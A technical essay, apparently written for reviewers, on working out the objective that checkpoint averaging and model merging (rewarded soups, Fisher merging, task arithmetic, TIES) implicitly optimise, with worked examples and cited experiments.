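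Curci and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the checkpoints becoming more alike. Across checkpoints from two decays, the distance between checkpoints and the gain from averaging had a correlation of 0.925. This is limited evidence for their explanation, because anything else that fell along with the learning rate would also correlate with the gain. When they added random noise to the decayed checkpoints before averaging to make them more varied, the result beat the plain average by at most 0.4 points, so variety itself doesn't seem to help much. Averaging removes the back-and-forth movement that a high learning rate causes, and a decay has already removed most of it.

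Averaging checkpoints over a wide window can make a model worse. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints about 94 billion tokens apart, averaging five checkpoints from the decay phase lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, and averaging all 13 available ones lowered it by 1.4. Li, Ma and colleagues found that early in training, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart did worse than no averaging. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a merged model is a good solution to the original problem just because its parents come from one run.

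Soofi S's developers compared a single checkpoint of the German-English model with 22 merges and kept the single checkpoint because no merge was clearly better in both languages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports that the learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its peak and stayed there for 1.58 trillion tokens before the selected checkpoint. The measures included bits per byte, which is the pre-training loss in other units, so lower is better. The merge with the best overall rank averaged 13 checkpoints from a further decay of the learning rate to zero, so extra training may account for some of its advantage. A merge of 16 checkpoints ending at the selected one is a fairer comparison. It improved German from 0.3656 to 0.3641 bits per byte and worsened English from 0.4390 to 0.4397. These changes, 0.4% and 0.2%, are too small to indicate a shift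 in what the model was optimised for.

A.X K2 did the opposite, possibly because of its learning rate schedule. SK Telecom held the learning rate at a tenth of its peak through the last stages of pre-training, then averaged checkpoints. Averaging could therefore substitute for the final decay that the schedule left out. SK Telecom reports that the merged model was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window, but gives no scores in that passage.

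### When the data or the reward changed inside the window

Everything so far assumes that the updates in the window all came from the same loss. Suppose instead that a one-weight model has the loss θ² for the first three checkpoints and sits at its minimum, 0. Then the developers switch to new data, for which the loss is (θ − 4)², and by the fourth checkpoint the weight has reached 4. The last checkpoint minimises the new loss alone. The average of the four is 1, which minimises

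0.75θ² + 0.25(θ − 4)²

Data that the developers used only in the last interval now has a quarter of the weight it had in the last checkpoint. This merge changed the objective, and the reviewer can write down the new one.

A changed reward would work the same way. Suppose the developers notice that their reward model favours flattery and replace it for the last quarter of a reinforcement learning run. If they average four equally spaced checkpoints, the merged weights contain only a quarter of the correction. A composite objective that listed only the corrected reward would not explain the remaining flattery. This prediction rests on the derivation, since the nearest experiments concern the order of pre-training data rather than changes of reward.

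*Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a small model on data in ascending order of quality. With an ordinary learning rate schedule, the best examples come last, when the rate is low and each step changes little. The paper's remedy, curriculum model averaging, holds the rate constant for the last part of training and takes the plain average of six checkpoints. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because by the rule above the five updates between the checkpoints have weights of 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so the very best data still counts least. The method can help only if the averaged stretch is shorter or gentler than the decay it replaces. The data in such a curriculum changes throughout the averaging window, so the exception always applies.

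To look for the exception, a reviewer should compare the start and end of the window, in tokens or steps, with the timing of every change in the data mixture, the reward, the KL coefficient and any auxiliary loss. A wider window is more likely to include a change. A.X K2's six checkpoints span about 8 billion tokens out of more than 8 trillion. Li, Ma and colleagues recommend a spacing of about 80 billion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model and usually average ten checkpoints, which makes a window of about 720 billion tokens. NVIDIA uses windows of 500 billion tokens. Automated merging also needs checking, because the procedure in *WSM* takes the latest checkpoints even if the data has just changed. With 12 checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart, the average still includes weights from before the change for the next 275 billion tokens.

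The Soofi S developers changed the proportions of each kind of data only between phases, so the data mixture is constant across any averaging window inside one phase. For A.X K2, the last two stages of pre-training used the same data mixture but different losses. The final stage trained the model to attend to only 2,048 earlier positions at a time, added a loss for the component that selects them, and changed the terms that balance the load across experts. If the 8-billion-token window lies wholly within the main part of that stage, the objective is the same throughout the window. SK Telecom gives only a combined length for the two stages, about 140 billion tokens, so a reviewer should ask where the final one began.

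When a mixture changed gradually, the update weights give a first estimate of the new shares. Suppose code made up 20% of the data in the first two of four equal intervals and 40% in the last two. The plain share is 30%. With uniform averaging it becomes

(1 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4) / 2.5 = 26%

The estimate is rough because it treats all updates as equally large and ignores how much later ones overwrite earlier ones. A falling learning rate also shrinks the later updates, so a reviewer who corrects the shares for averaging should also correct them for learning rate decay. Otherwise, the reviewer would assign different objectives to two nearly equivalent pipelines.

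A reviewer with access to the training batches could check such estimates using a method from *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025). The paper proposes running the finished model on its own training data and plotting the loss against the point in training when the model saw each batch. The curve is lowest where the data had the strongest lasting effect on the model, which with some schedules is well before the end of training. The reviewer could draw this curve for both the last checkpoint and the average. If averaging reduced the influence of the last interval, the gap between the curves should be largest there.

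*Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a series of averages along a run, finds the main direction in which they move, and pushes the latest average further in that direction. If the push equals the last movement between two averages of four checkpoints, it adds 0.25 to the weight of every update in the window, giving 1.25, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Decaying the learning rate from its original value could not produce these weights, because the first is above 1. The method chooses the size of the push by searching for the lowest validation loss. As long as that is the loss the run was already lowering, the search is a small extra training step on the same objective. But for Pythia-12B, Zhou and colleagues guided the search with an average benchmark score, apparently the same one they report rising from 57.07 for the plain checkpoint average to 57.47. In that case, the record also needs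 to include the benchmark average as a selection score.

### Whether flatness belongs in the objective

The 2018 work on stochastic weight averaging explained its benefits differently. At a high learning rate, checkpoints scatter around the edge of a region of low loss, and their average lands nearer the centre, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. New data has a slightly different loss surface from the training data. If the difference is like a small random shift in the weights, with variance σ² for each, the expected loss on new data is about

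L(θ) + ½σ² tr(H)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix that records the loss's curvature, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. In a flat region the second term is small.

This term arguably belongs in the composite objective, because developers sometimes average to get a flat solution, and a reviewer would record other deliberate preferences of this kind. SK Telecom, for example, lists flatness among its reasons for averaging. The term might also explain an odd result from Tian and colleagues. On language-modelling loss, which pre-training lowers, their merged model was slightly worse than the decayed model (0.697 against 0.675), yet it did better on the benchmarks. They take this as a sign of better generalisation.

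The case for leaving flatness out seems stronger. Averaging can lower the ordinary loss without any preference for flatness. Near a minimum, a checkpoint that misses it by δ has an excess loss of about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss. If k checkpoints miss by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the excess loss of their average is 1/k of theirs. Li, Ma and colleagues use the same formula to argue that merging works best when the checkpoints' errors point in opposing directions. They are right, but in a bowl-shaped region the average's loss is never higher than the checkpoints' mean loss, whatever the directions, though beating the last checkpoint is a harder test.

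Zhou and colleagues also regard flatness as an incomplete explanation. They picture the loss as a river valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Training bounces between the walls while it drifts downstream, and averaging cancels the bouncing. In a small GPT-2 model, the loss halfway between two neighbouring checkpoints was lower than at either, as expected if they lay on opposite walls. Between neighbouring averages, the loss fell from one to the next. On this account, the average is a better solution to the original problem, so the objective needs no new term. The higher loss that Tian and colleagues measured does not contradict this, because they compared the average with a decayed model, which had also stopped bouncing. Averaging could imitate decay imperfectly and so give a slightly higher loss.

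There is also less for flatness to explain in language models than in the image classifiers for which the idea was popular. Those classifiers train on the same images many times, which opens a gap between training loss and loss on new data. In pre-training, a language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times, so the gap is usually small. There are exceptions, such as Soofi S, whose developers repeated their best German web text 8.4 times in the first phase.

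A more basic objection is that curvature can change when the model's behaviour does not. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying a unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten changes the curvature but leaves every output the same. A flatness term would then give different values to two models with identical outputs. A reviewer also couldn't check the term against behaviour, because a preference for flat regions doesn't predict whether a model will flatter its users or refuse a harmful request.

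Flatness is therefore best listed in the record of the merge, as the developers' reason for averaging. It should enter the composite objective only if the developers measured it and penalised its absence during training, which would make it a stated loss with a coefficient.

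## Finding the objective weights implied by averaging models trained for different goals

When developers average models trained on different losses, the merged model reflects some mixture of those losses, and the reviewer has to work out the proportions. These usually differ from the merge coefficients because they also depend on how sharply each loss rises away from its minimum. Averaging a helpfulness model and a safety model equally, for example, doesn't usually give the objective equal parts helpfulness and safety, and sometimes no proportions fit the merged model.

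The basic analysis comes from *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). The method fine-tunes a separate copy of a pre-trained model on each of several rewards, then averages the copies using coefficients the user chooses. The usual alternative is to train on a weighted sum of the rewards, which takes a new run for every choice of weights. An appendix works out when averaging gives the same result as training on the weighted sum.

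### From merge coefficients to objective weights

Suppose each reward falls away from its maximum at the same rate in every direction:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

Here θᵢ is the parent that maximises reward i, and ηᵢ measures the reward's curvature. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ + … to zero gives its maximum:

θ = (μ₁η₁θ₁ + μ₂η₂θ₂ + …) / (μ₁η₁ + μ₂η₂ + …)

This is an average of the parents in which each merge coefficient λᵢ is proportional to μᵢηᵢ. Rame and colleagues start from the μ's that a user wants and look for the λ's. A reviewer who has the λ's and wants the μ's can use the inverse relation, in which μᵢ is proportional to λᵢ/ηᵢ. The same holds for losses.

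For example, take a model with one weight, θ, and the losses L₁ = θ² and L₂ = 9(θ − 1)². Their curvatures are in the ratio 1 to 9. The parent models have θ = 0 and θ = 1, so averaging them equally gives θ = 0.5. The implied objective weights are proportional to 0.5/1 and 0.5/9, so they are 0.9 and 0.1. To check, 0.9L₁ + 0.1L₂ equals 0.9[θ² + (θ − 1)²], which is lowest at θ = 0.5.

The flatter loss gets the larger weight. Training on an equal mixture of the two losses would have ended at 0.9, close to the second parent, because L₂ rises steeply away from that parent. Merging doesn't account for this steepness, so the merged model has a loss of 2.25 on L₂ but only 0.25 on L₁. If L₂ were the safety loss, a reviewer who described the objective as "half safety" would overstate safety's share by a factor of five.

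These weights depend on the units of the losses. Doubling a reward doesn't move its maximum, so the parent and merged models stay the same, but it doubles the curvature and therefore halves that reward's implied weight relative to the others. In the example, if the developers had recorded L₂ as (θ − 1)², the implied weights would be equal. Reward models from different sources often use unrelated scales, so a reviewer should always state the weights together with the exact losses they multiply.

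A shared KL penalty brings the implied objective weights closer to the merge coefficients. If two parents have the same reference model, β and prompts, the penalty adds about the same curvature to both losses. Adding 8 to the curvatures of 1 and 9 gives 9 and 17, so a half-and-half merge then implies objective weights of about 0.65 and 0.35.

For two parents, the reviewer can measure each parent's loss on L₁ and L₂ instead of the full curvature, which nobody can measure for a model with billions of weights. Let Δ₁ be how much worse the second parent does than the first on L₁, and Δ₂ how much worse the first does than the second on L₂. If both losses are quadratic, rearranging a formula in the proof by Rame and colleagues shows that μᵢ is proportional to λᵢ/Δᵢ.

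Suppose a mathematics expert has a loss of 0.50 on mathematics data and 1.20 on code data, and a code expert has 0.60 on mathematics data and 0.80 on code data. Then Δ is 0.10 for mathematics and 0.40 for code, and an equal merge implies weights of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.2 for code. Under the quadratic assumption, the merged model's loss on each kind of data should be a quarter of Δ higher than the matching expert's, which gives 0.525 on mathematics and 0.90 on code. If the measured losses are far from these, the reviewer shouldn't rely on the weights.

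### When no weights fit

The formula for two parents always returns a pair of weights, even when no pair is right. This can happen when the curvatures differ from one direction to another, as they do in real networks. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the losses

L₁ = x² + 9y²

L₂ = 9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

The parent models sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each loss is sharp in the direction where the other is flat. The merged model, at their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), has a value of 2.5 on both losses. It is Pareto-dominated by the point (0.9, 0.1), which has a value of 0.9 on both.

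No weights fit because the two directions require different ones. For the merge to be at the minimum along x, the weights would have to be 0.9 and 0.1, and along y they would have to be 0.1 and 0.9. The four-measurement formula returns 0.5 and 0.5, because both Δ's are 10. With those weights, the midpoint is the best point on the line between the parents, but the best point overall, (0.9, 0.1), is off the line. Choosing another λ wouldn't help, since every point strictly between these two parents is dominated by some other point. A reviewer can detect such cases by checking whether any positive weights make the losses' gradients cancel at the merged model.

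Rame and colleagues give a limit on how much a merge can lose in this way. Their Lemma 3 covers two quadratic rewards whose curvature may differ by direction, as long as the directions are the same for both. The gap is the difference between the best possible weighted sum and the best that any merge of the two parents can reach. When Δ₁ and Δ₂ both equal Δ, the lemma states that

gap ≤ μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)²Δ / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M]

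where μ is the weight on the second reward and M is the largest ratio between the two curvatures in any direction. In the example μ is 0.5, M is 9 and Δ is 10, so the limit is

(0.5² × 0.5² × 8² × 10) / (0.5 × 0.5 × 8² + 9) = 40/25 = 1.6

The actual gap is 2.5 − 0.9, which is also 1.6, so this example loses as much as the lemma allows.

With equal weights, the limit is zero when M is 1, about 3% of Δ when M is 2, and 16% when M is 9. It approaches 25% as M grows, which is uninformative because each loss at the midpoint is a quarter of Δ above its minimum anyway. A model with billions of weights almost certainly has some direction in which one loss is far sharper than the other, so a limit that depends on the largest ratio gives a reviewer little reassurance.

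The proof gives a more useful quantity, the λ that would be best for each direction alone. The gap is the spread of these values around their mean, with more weight on directions where the losses are sharp and the parents are far apart. If one loss is three times as sharp as the other in every direction, there is no spread, and an equal merge exactly minimises a sum of the losses with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

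Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, use a similar example to criticise the common practice of setting λ equal to the desired μ. Their two rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

With equal objective weights, the average reward is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. The half-and-half merge is at (2, 0), where the average reward is −3.5. About 70% of this gap comes from the choice of λ, since giving the second parent a weight of 5/7 instead of 1/2 would raise the average reward to −2.86. The rest comes from having to stay on the line between the parents.

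Xie and colleagues propose training each parent on a mixture of the rewards. In their example, one parent learns from 40% r₁ and 60% r₂, and the other from the reverse. These parents are closer together, and their average is at about (2, −0.58), where the reward is nearly the best possible. A reviewer of such a merge needs to record each parent's mixture before estimating the implied weights. Here an equal merge implies nearly equal weights on r₁ and r₂, because the two mixtures balance.

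### What Fisher-weighted merging changes

An ordinary average uses one coefficient per parent for the whole network. Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel introduced in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021), uses a different one for every weight. For weight j it computes

θⱼ = (λ₁F₁ⱼθ₁ⱼ + λ₂F₂ⱼθ₂ⱼ) / (λ₁F₁ⱼ + λ₂F₂ⱼ)

where Fᵢⱼ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly parent i's output probabilities respond to a change in weight j. Matena and Raffel describe the result as the weights that are jointly most probable given what each parent learned.

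This removes both problems if the Fisher information equals the curvature. In the two-weight example, it gives x = 9/10 and y = 1/10, which minimizes the equally weighted sum. The merge coefficients are then the objective weights, so a reviewer can copy them from the recipe.

That equality is plausible for parents trained to predict the next token, because the Fisher information approximates the curvature of that loss when the model fits its data well. It is much less plausible for reinforcement learning, where the Fisher information measures how fast the policy's answers change as its weights change, but the reviewer needs to know how fast the reward falls. To a second-order approximation, Fisher-merging several policies minimises a λ-weighted sum of the KL divergences from the parents to the merged model. This implied objective favours similarity to the parents and doesn't include the rewards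 they were trained on.

Rame and colleagues expected the main obstacle to be the amount of computation needed to obtain the Fisher information for billions of weights. In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this computation by using the running average of each weight's squared gradient that the popular optimiser Adam already keeps during training. This average can stand in for the Fisher information. A reviewer inside the company could use the same averages if the developers saved the optimiser's state along with the parent models.

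Mahdavinia and colleagues compared these averages across versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned separately for skills such as mathematics, code and instruction following. They found "remarkably similar curvature structures" and suggest that this is why plain averaging works so well. If they are right, many merges of supervised models should have an implied objective. But two losses can have the same curvature structure even when one is several times sharper overall, and the reviewer needs that ratio to convert λ into μ.

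Fisher merging has also worked less well in practice than the theory suggests. *You Only Merge Once* (Chen and Kwok, 2024) reports results for eight image classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained model. A plain average scored 65.8% across the eight tasks, Fisher merging 68.3%, and a single model trained on all eight tasks 88.9%. If the Fisher weights had fully corrected for curvature and the losses were roughly quadratic, the merge should have come close to the jointly trained model. It closed only 2.5 points of the 23.1-point gap between the plain average and that model. A reviewer should therefore treat λ = μ as a hypothesis to test, even for a Fisher merge.

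### Interpolation against training on the weighted sum

Rame and colleagues tested plain interpolation on several kinds of model. In most tests they varied λ from 0 to 1, plotted the merged models' scores on two rewards, and compared the curve with models trained directly on weighted sums of those rewards. The table lists the main comparisons, measured by the area between a curve and an ideal point, so lower is better.

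| Task | Rewards | Interpolation compared with weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, LLaMA-7b | Completeness, factuality | Slightly worse (0.367 against 0.340) |
| Reddit summaries, LLaMA-7b | Completeness, factuality | Slightly better (1.176 against 1.186) |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | Equal (0.140 each) |
| Image captions | BLEU1, METEOR | Worse |
| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores | Better |
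| Image generation | The same two and a safety score | Worse |
| Simulated walking | Speed, with and without a penalty on effort | Slightly worse |

BLEU1, ROUGE and METEOR all measure how well a caption matches ones that people wrote, but only fine-tuning on METEOR lowered the other scores. The safety score conflicted with image quality because the detector flagged poor images less often. Rame and colleagues conclude that interpolation works best when the rewards are similar. Opposed rewards push the parents further apart and make their curvatures differ more, which raises the limit in Lemma 3.

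They make a reasonable case that interpolation is near-optimal for similar rewards. The curves nearly coincide for a seven-billion-parameter language model, and still looked good when the team doubled the length of fine-tuning on news summaries and captions. In captioning, setting λ equal to the desired μ came close to the best result. Most of these merges also did about as well as ordinary training on the weighted rewards, close enough for a reviewer to restate the merges as a loss.

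But two matching curves show only that each merge performs like a model trained with some weights, not that those weights equal the merge coefficients. The captioning result is better evidence that they are equal, though it may depend on the scales of the two rewards. Under the four-measurement formula, λ and μ agree when the Δ's are about equal, which they wouldn't be for two reward models with very different ranges.

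In another captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues interpolated between the two specialists and a model trained on both rewards. This gave a better curve than interpolating between the specialists alone, which they acknowledge limits the claim that the original merges were Pareto-optimal.

The dependence on similar rewards is a problem for a reviewer, who will usually care most about goals that conflict, such as helpfulness and refusing harmful requests. Similar rewards are also not enough by themselves. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a small experiment with a simulated running robot and two reward functions that weighted the same components 60–40 and 40–60. The two policies started from the same initial weights, but interpolating between them did not produce an adequate compromise. The paper suggests that they lacked linear mode connectivity.

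Chen and Kwok found a similar weakness with pre-trained models. They interpolated between a classifier of satellite scenes and a classifier of traffic signs, and called the results in the middle "notably poor". Their method adds a small component, tuned on unlabelled images, that adapts the merge to the user's preferences. Except near the two ends, its models dominated most of the interpolated ones. Lemma 3 predicts this pattern, since the limit is zero when one goal has all the weight and largest when the two are balanced. The comparison used accuracy rather than the training loss, so it is strong evidence of domination but not quite proof.

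They also tried *MAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which searches for better merge coefficients. It evaluates a sample of merges, fits each task's score as a quadratic function of the coefficients, and uses these functions to find the best trade-offs between tasks. This takes little compute because the functions are small, with six parameters per task for two parent models and 45 for eight. Li and colleagues justify the quadratic form by the small size of the task vectors, which in their image models were only 1% to 2% as large as the pre-trained weights.

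In Chen and Kwok's test, MAP did somewhat better than interpolation in the middle region with the same two parents. Its coefficients don't have to sum to one, which may explain the difference. MAP could therefore help a reviewer find a merge that dominates the one under review. If it finds none, the merge under review could still be dominated, because MAP compares merges only with other merges, and a model off the line or plane they span could be better than all of them.

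### Tests on language models in 2026

In reinforcement learning, developers often merge models because they can't train one model jointly on all the tasks. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) argues that joint training is impractical in real applications because every task's environment and reward model must run in parallel. A reviewer will therefore rarely have a jointly trained model to compare with the merge, and has to rely on experiments where researchers trained both.

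*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes the broadest of these. The team trained five copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, one each on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, and trained another copy on all five together. Across nine benchmarks, the jointly trained model had a mean score of 61.2, compared with 53.7 for a plain average of the five experts' weights and 61.0 for a TIES merge of the same experts. The TIES merge matched the plain average on one benchmark and beat it on the other eight, so it Pareto-dominates the plain average on these measures.

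Dilution is a likely explanation, since a plain average keeps only a fifth of each expert's parameter change. If the other four losses are nearly flat along the direction of that change, a model trained on the weighted sum would keep almost all of it, and no choice of μ's would account for the plain average. The TIES merge is a better candidate for an implied objective because its scores are close to the jointly trained model's.

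The two models still differed when the team asked each one to read the full reasoning behind its own solutions and judge whether they were correct. The merged model averaged 82.3 on this test and the jointly trained one 58.1, while the model from which both had started scored 83.3. An objective made up of the five rewards would describe the two models' benchmark scores about equally well but would not account for this difference.

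*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports closer agreement between merged and jointly trained models. McClendon trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on easy tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, another on medium tasks, and a third on both. The jointly trained copy completed 16.1% of the 168 test tasks, while two merges of the other copies completed 14.3% and 15.5%. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the jointly trained model alone runs from 10.7% to 21.4%.

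However, training rewarded the share of a task's checks that the agent passed, not completion. The jointly trained model averaged 0.539 on this measure, and the merges averaged 0.446 and 0.459. These differences are statistically significant, but McClendon warns against reading much into them, because he trained each model only once and the medium-task specialist ranked above the merges on this measure but below them on completion. His caution makes sense for judging which model is more capable, but the share of checks passed is more relevant than completion for reconstructing an objective. It suggests that the merges fell short of what training on the combined reward would have achieved.

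The way the parents were trained may also affect how well they merge. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), plain averaging lowered scores by an average of 22% for supervised models and 17% for models trained by reinforcement learning. With TIES, the declines were 19% and 7.1%. These declines are measured against the separate specialists, so they don't directly test for an implied objective. But a merge that keeps more than 90% of its parents' performance is harder for another model to dominate.

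In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) compared merging with joint training for supervised models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucination. They trained one parent on labeled single answers and the other on pairs in which only one answer met the criterion. Across six criteria, the jointly trained judge scored 90.4 on single answers. Even with the best λ for each criterion, the merged judge scored 86.6, below the 87.9 of the parent trained only on single answers.

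Zangooei and colleagues prove that, for quadratic losses, merging and joint training give the same model if the two losses have the same curvature. They therefore take the gap between the two models as evidence that the curvatures differ. This is probably part of the explanation, but curvature doesn't capture everything the jointly trained judge gained from the pairs. Each pair isolated the feature that decided the label, which seems to have helped the judge with new answers. But if a model has already reached the minimum of the training loss for single answers, adding a second loss can only raise that loss.

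Zangooei and colleagues expect the opposite result when the parents learn from separately collected data, because such parents make largely unrelated errors and averaging cancels some of them. They cite Prometheus 2, an earlier judge model for which merging beat joint training. Rame and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the merges that beat weighted training in their experiments. A merged model can therefore do better on new data than a jointly trained one without being closer to the minimum of the weighted sum. Before attributing such a result to particular objective weights, a reviewer should also compare the two models' losses on the training data.

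## Accounting for added, scaled and subtracted task vectors

The objective weights in the last section are for parents that each reached the minimum of their own loss and were merged with coefficients that sum to one. Task arithmetic often meets neither condition. Developers may stop fine-tuning early, and the coefficients on their task vectors can sum to three or include negative values. For these merges, it helps to look at the direction in which each parent moved from the starting model, because the gradient of the parent's loss determines that direction early in training.

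Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned an image model separately on eight classification tasks and added the resulting task vectors to the original model. Adding two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, and the best sum of all eight kept 91.2%.

### A sum of task vectors as a step of joint training

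Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, proved the result behind Crisostomi's claim that a task vector approximates a gradient. (This is not the group that developed Extra-Merge.) If each parent takes one step of gradient descent on its full dataset, its task vector is −η∇Lₜ(θ₀), where ∇Lₜ is the gradient of its loss. Here η is the learning rate, not the curvature as in the last section. Adding the task vectors then gives

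θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₖ) = θ₀ − λη[∇L₁(θ₀) + … + ∇Lₖ(θ₀)]

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on the summed loss, with learning rate λη. The match is exact after one step, but more steps introduce a difference of order η² whose size depends on the losses' curvature.

For example, take L₁ = ½(θ − 1)² and L₂ = 2(θ + 2)², a starting weight of 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1.

| Steps | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Sum of task vectors | Joint training |
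|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −1.28 | −1.09 | −1.05 |
| Until convergence | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1.4 |

The gap appears at the second step because the parents compute their gradients at 0.1 and −0.8, while joint training computes both at −0.7. The first parent's point is 0.8 too high on a loss with curvature 1, and the second's is 0.1 too low on a loss with curvature 4. The summed gradient is therefore off by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and multiplying by the learning rate gives a gap of 0.04. As printed, the paper's general formula gives a gap of the same size but the opposite sign.

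The sum of the task vectors still has an implied objective when the parents have trained to convergence. The two gradients cancel at −1 if L₁ has a weight of 2/3 and L₂ has a weight of 1/3. The same recipe therefore implies equal loss weights after a single step and a two-to-one ratio at convergence, so a reviewer needs to know how far each parent trained before interpreting the coefficients.

When fine-tuning was short, the objective weight μₜ is, to first order, proportional to the merge coefficient λₜ × learning rate × number of steps. A parent with twice the learning rate, or twice as many steps, has moved about twice as far along its gradient, so its loss counts double for the same merge coefficient.

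The theorem is exact only for a single step of full-batch gradient descent, which Zhou and colleagues call "one epoch" of fine-tuning. An ordinary epoch takes hundreds or thousands of steps on small batches. Lowering the learning rate η doesn't help if training lasts correspondingly longer, because their bound on the gap grows with the square of η and roughly the square of the number of steps. The explicit bound also covers only feed-forward networks, not transformers.

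Even the exact case fails with the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The parents in the example would move to 0.1 and −0.1, so their task vectors would cancel, while joint training would move to −0.1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to Adam but say that the intuition still holds, which seems optimistic when one loss has much larger gradients than another.

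The experiments used seven image-classification benchmarks. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient size, and the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's. Merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. These results are good evidence that a task vector keeps pointing roughly along the initial gradient, but weaker evidence that the merge resembles joint training, because the accuracy comparison was between two kinds of merge.

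*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) explains the method's success differently, by weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. If this held perfectly and every specialist had converged, adding all their task vectors to the base model would match each specialist on its own data, and so minimise every weighted sum of the losses. The merge would have an implied objective, but the weights μ would be undetermined, so a reviewer could list the losses but should not assign them proportions.

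### Coefficients above one and below zero

A coefficient above 1 moves the model further in a parent's direction than the parent itself went. Whether that amounts to more training depends on where the parent stopped. After one step, the second parent in the example is at −0.8, and scaling its task vector by 1.5 gives −1.2, which lowers L₂ from 2.88 to 1.28. After convergence, the same scaling moves it from −2 to −3, which raises L₂ from 0 to 2 and L₁ from 4.5 to 8, so the scaled model is worse than the unscaled parent on both.

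A reviewer can distinguish the two cases by measuring the parent's training loss with λ = 1 and with the developer's λ. If the loss is lower with the developer's λ, the scaling worked like further training, and a larger μ is a fair description. If the loss is higher, the merge overshot, and it would be wrong to describe it as putting more weight on this loss. When the developer applies the same λ above 1 to every task vector, the fine-tuning losses keep the same weights relative to each other but gain weight relative to whatever the starting model had learned.

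To first order, subtracting a task vector raises a loss that some training stage had lowered. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A composite objective that listed the loss of each training stage would include the toxic comments with the wrong sign, as if the developers had wanted the model to write them.

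The minus sign on the loss describes subtraction only to first order, and actually training on the negated loss gives a very different model. When Ilharco and colleagues raised the same loss by gradient ascent, the toxic outputs disappeared but perplexity exceeded ten billion. The one-weight example shows why. Fine-tuning on L₁ slows down as the weight nears the minimum at 1, so subtracting the finished task vector from the starting weight only takes it to −1, where L₁ is 2. Gradient ascent speeds up because every step increases the distance from the minimum by 10%. After 50 steps, the weight is about −116 and L₁ is nearly 6,900.

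A loss with a minus sign usually has no minimum, so the merged weights can't be close to one. The first section's restriction to positive μ's also rules out an implied objective of this kind. The composite objective should describe the subtraction as a limited push away from a named loss and give the measured increase in that loss.

Sometimes a constraint describes the effect of subtracting a task vector better than a negative weight does. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tests subtraction by reporting the lowest accuracy on the target task that keeps at least 95% of the performance on a control task. Developers who choose λ this way raise the target task's loss as far as they can along a single direction while limiting the damage to the control task. The record then needs to include the control task and the limit.

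A minus sign in a merging recipe doesn't always mean that a loss was raised. For example, θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₀ subtracts the starting model θ₀ but adds both task vectors, because it equals θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀). A reviewer should therefore rewrite a recipe in terms of task vectors before interpreting its signs.

The "task analogies" of Ilharco and colleagues are harder to interpret. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled examples, they started with a task vector from labelled Amazon reviews, added one from unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from unlabelled Amazon text. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. To first order, subtracting the last vector raises the loss on Amazon text, but it is meant to cancel whatever is specific to Amazon in the first vector. The whole merge could raise or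 lower that loss, so the reviewer has to measure it.

### How TIES and DARE change the reading

TIES tries to stop task vectors from cancelling each other. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, define it in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest entries, typically the top 20%, and setting the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and keep the sign of the total.
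3. Average the non-zero entries that have this sign, ignoring the rest.

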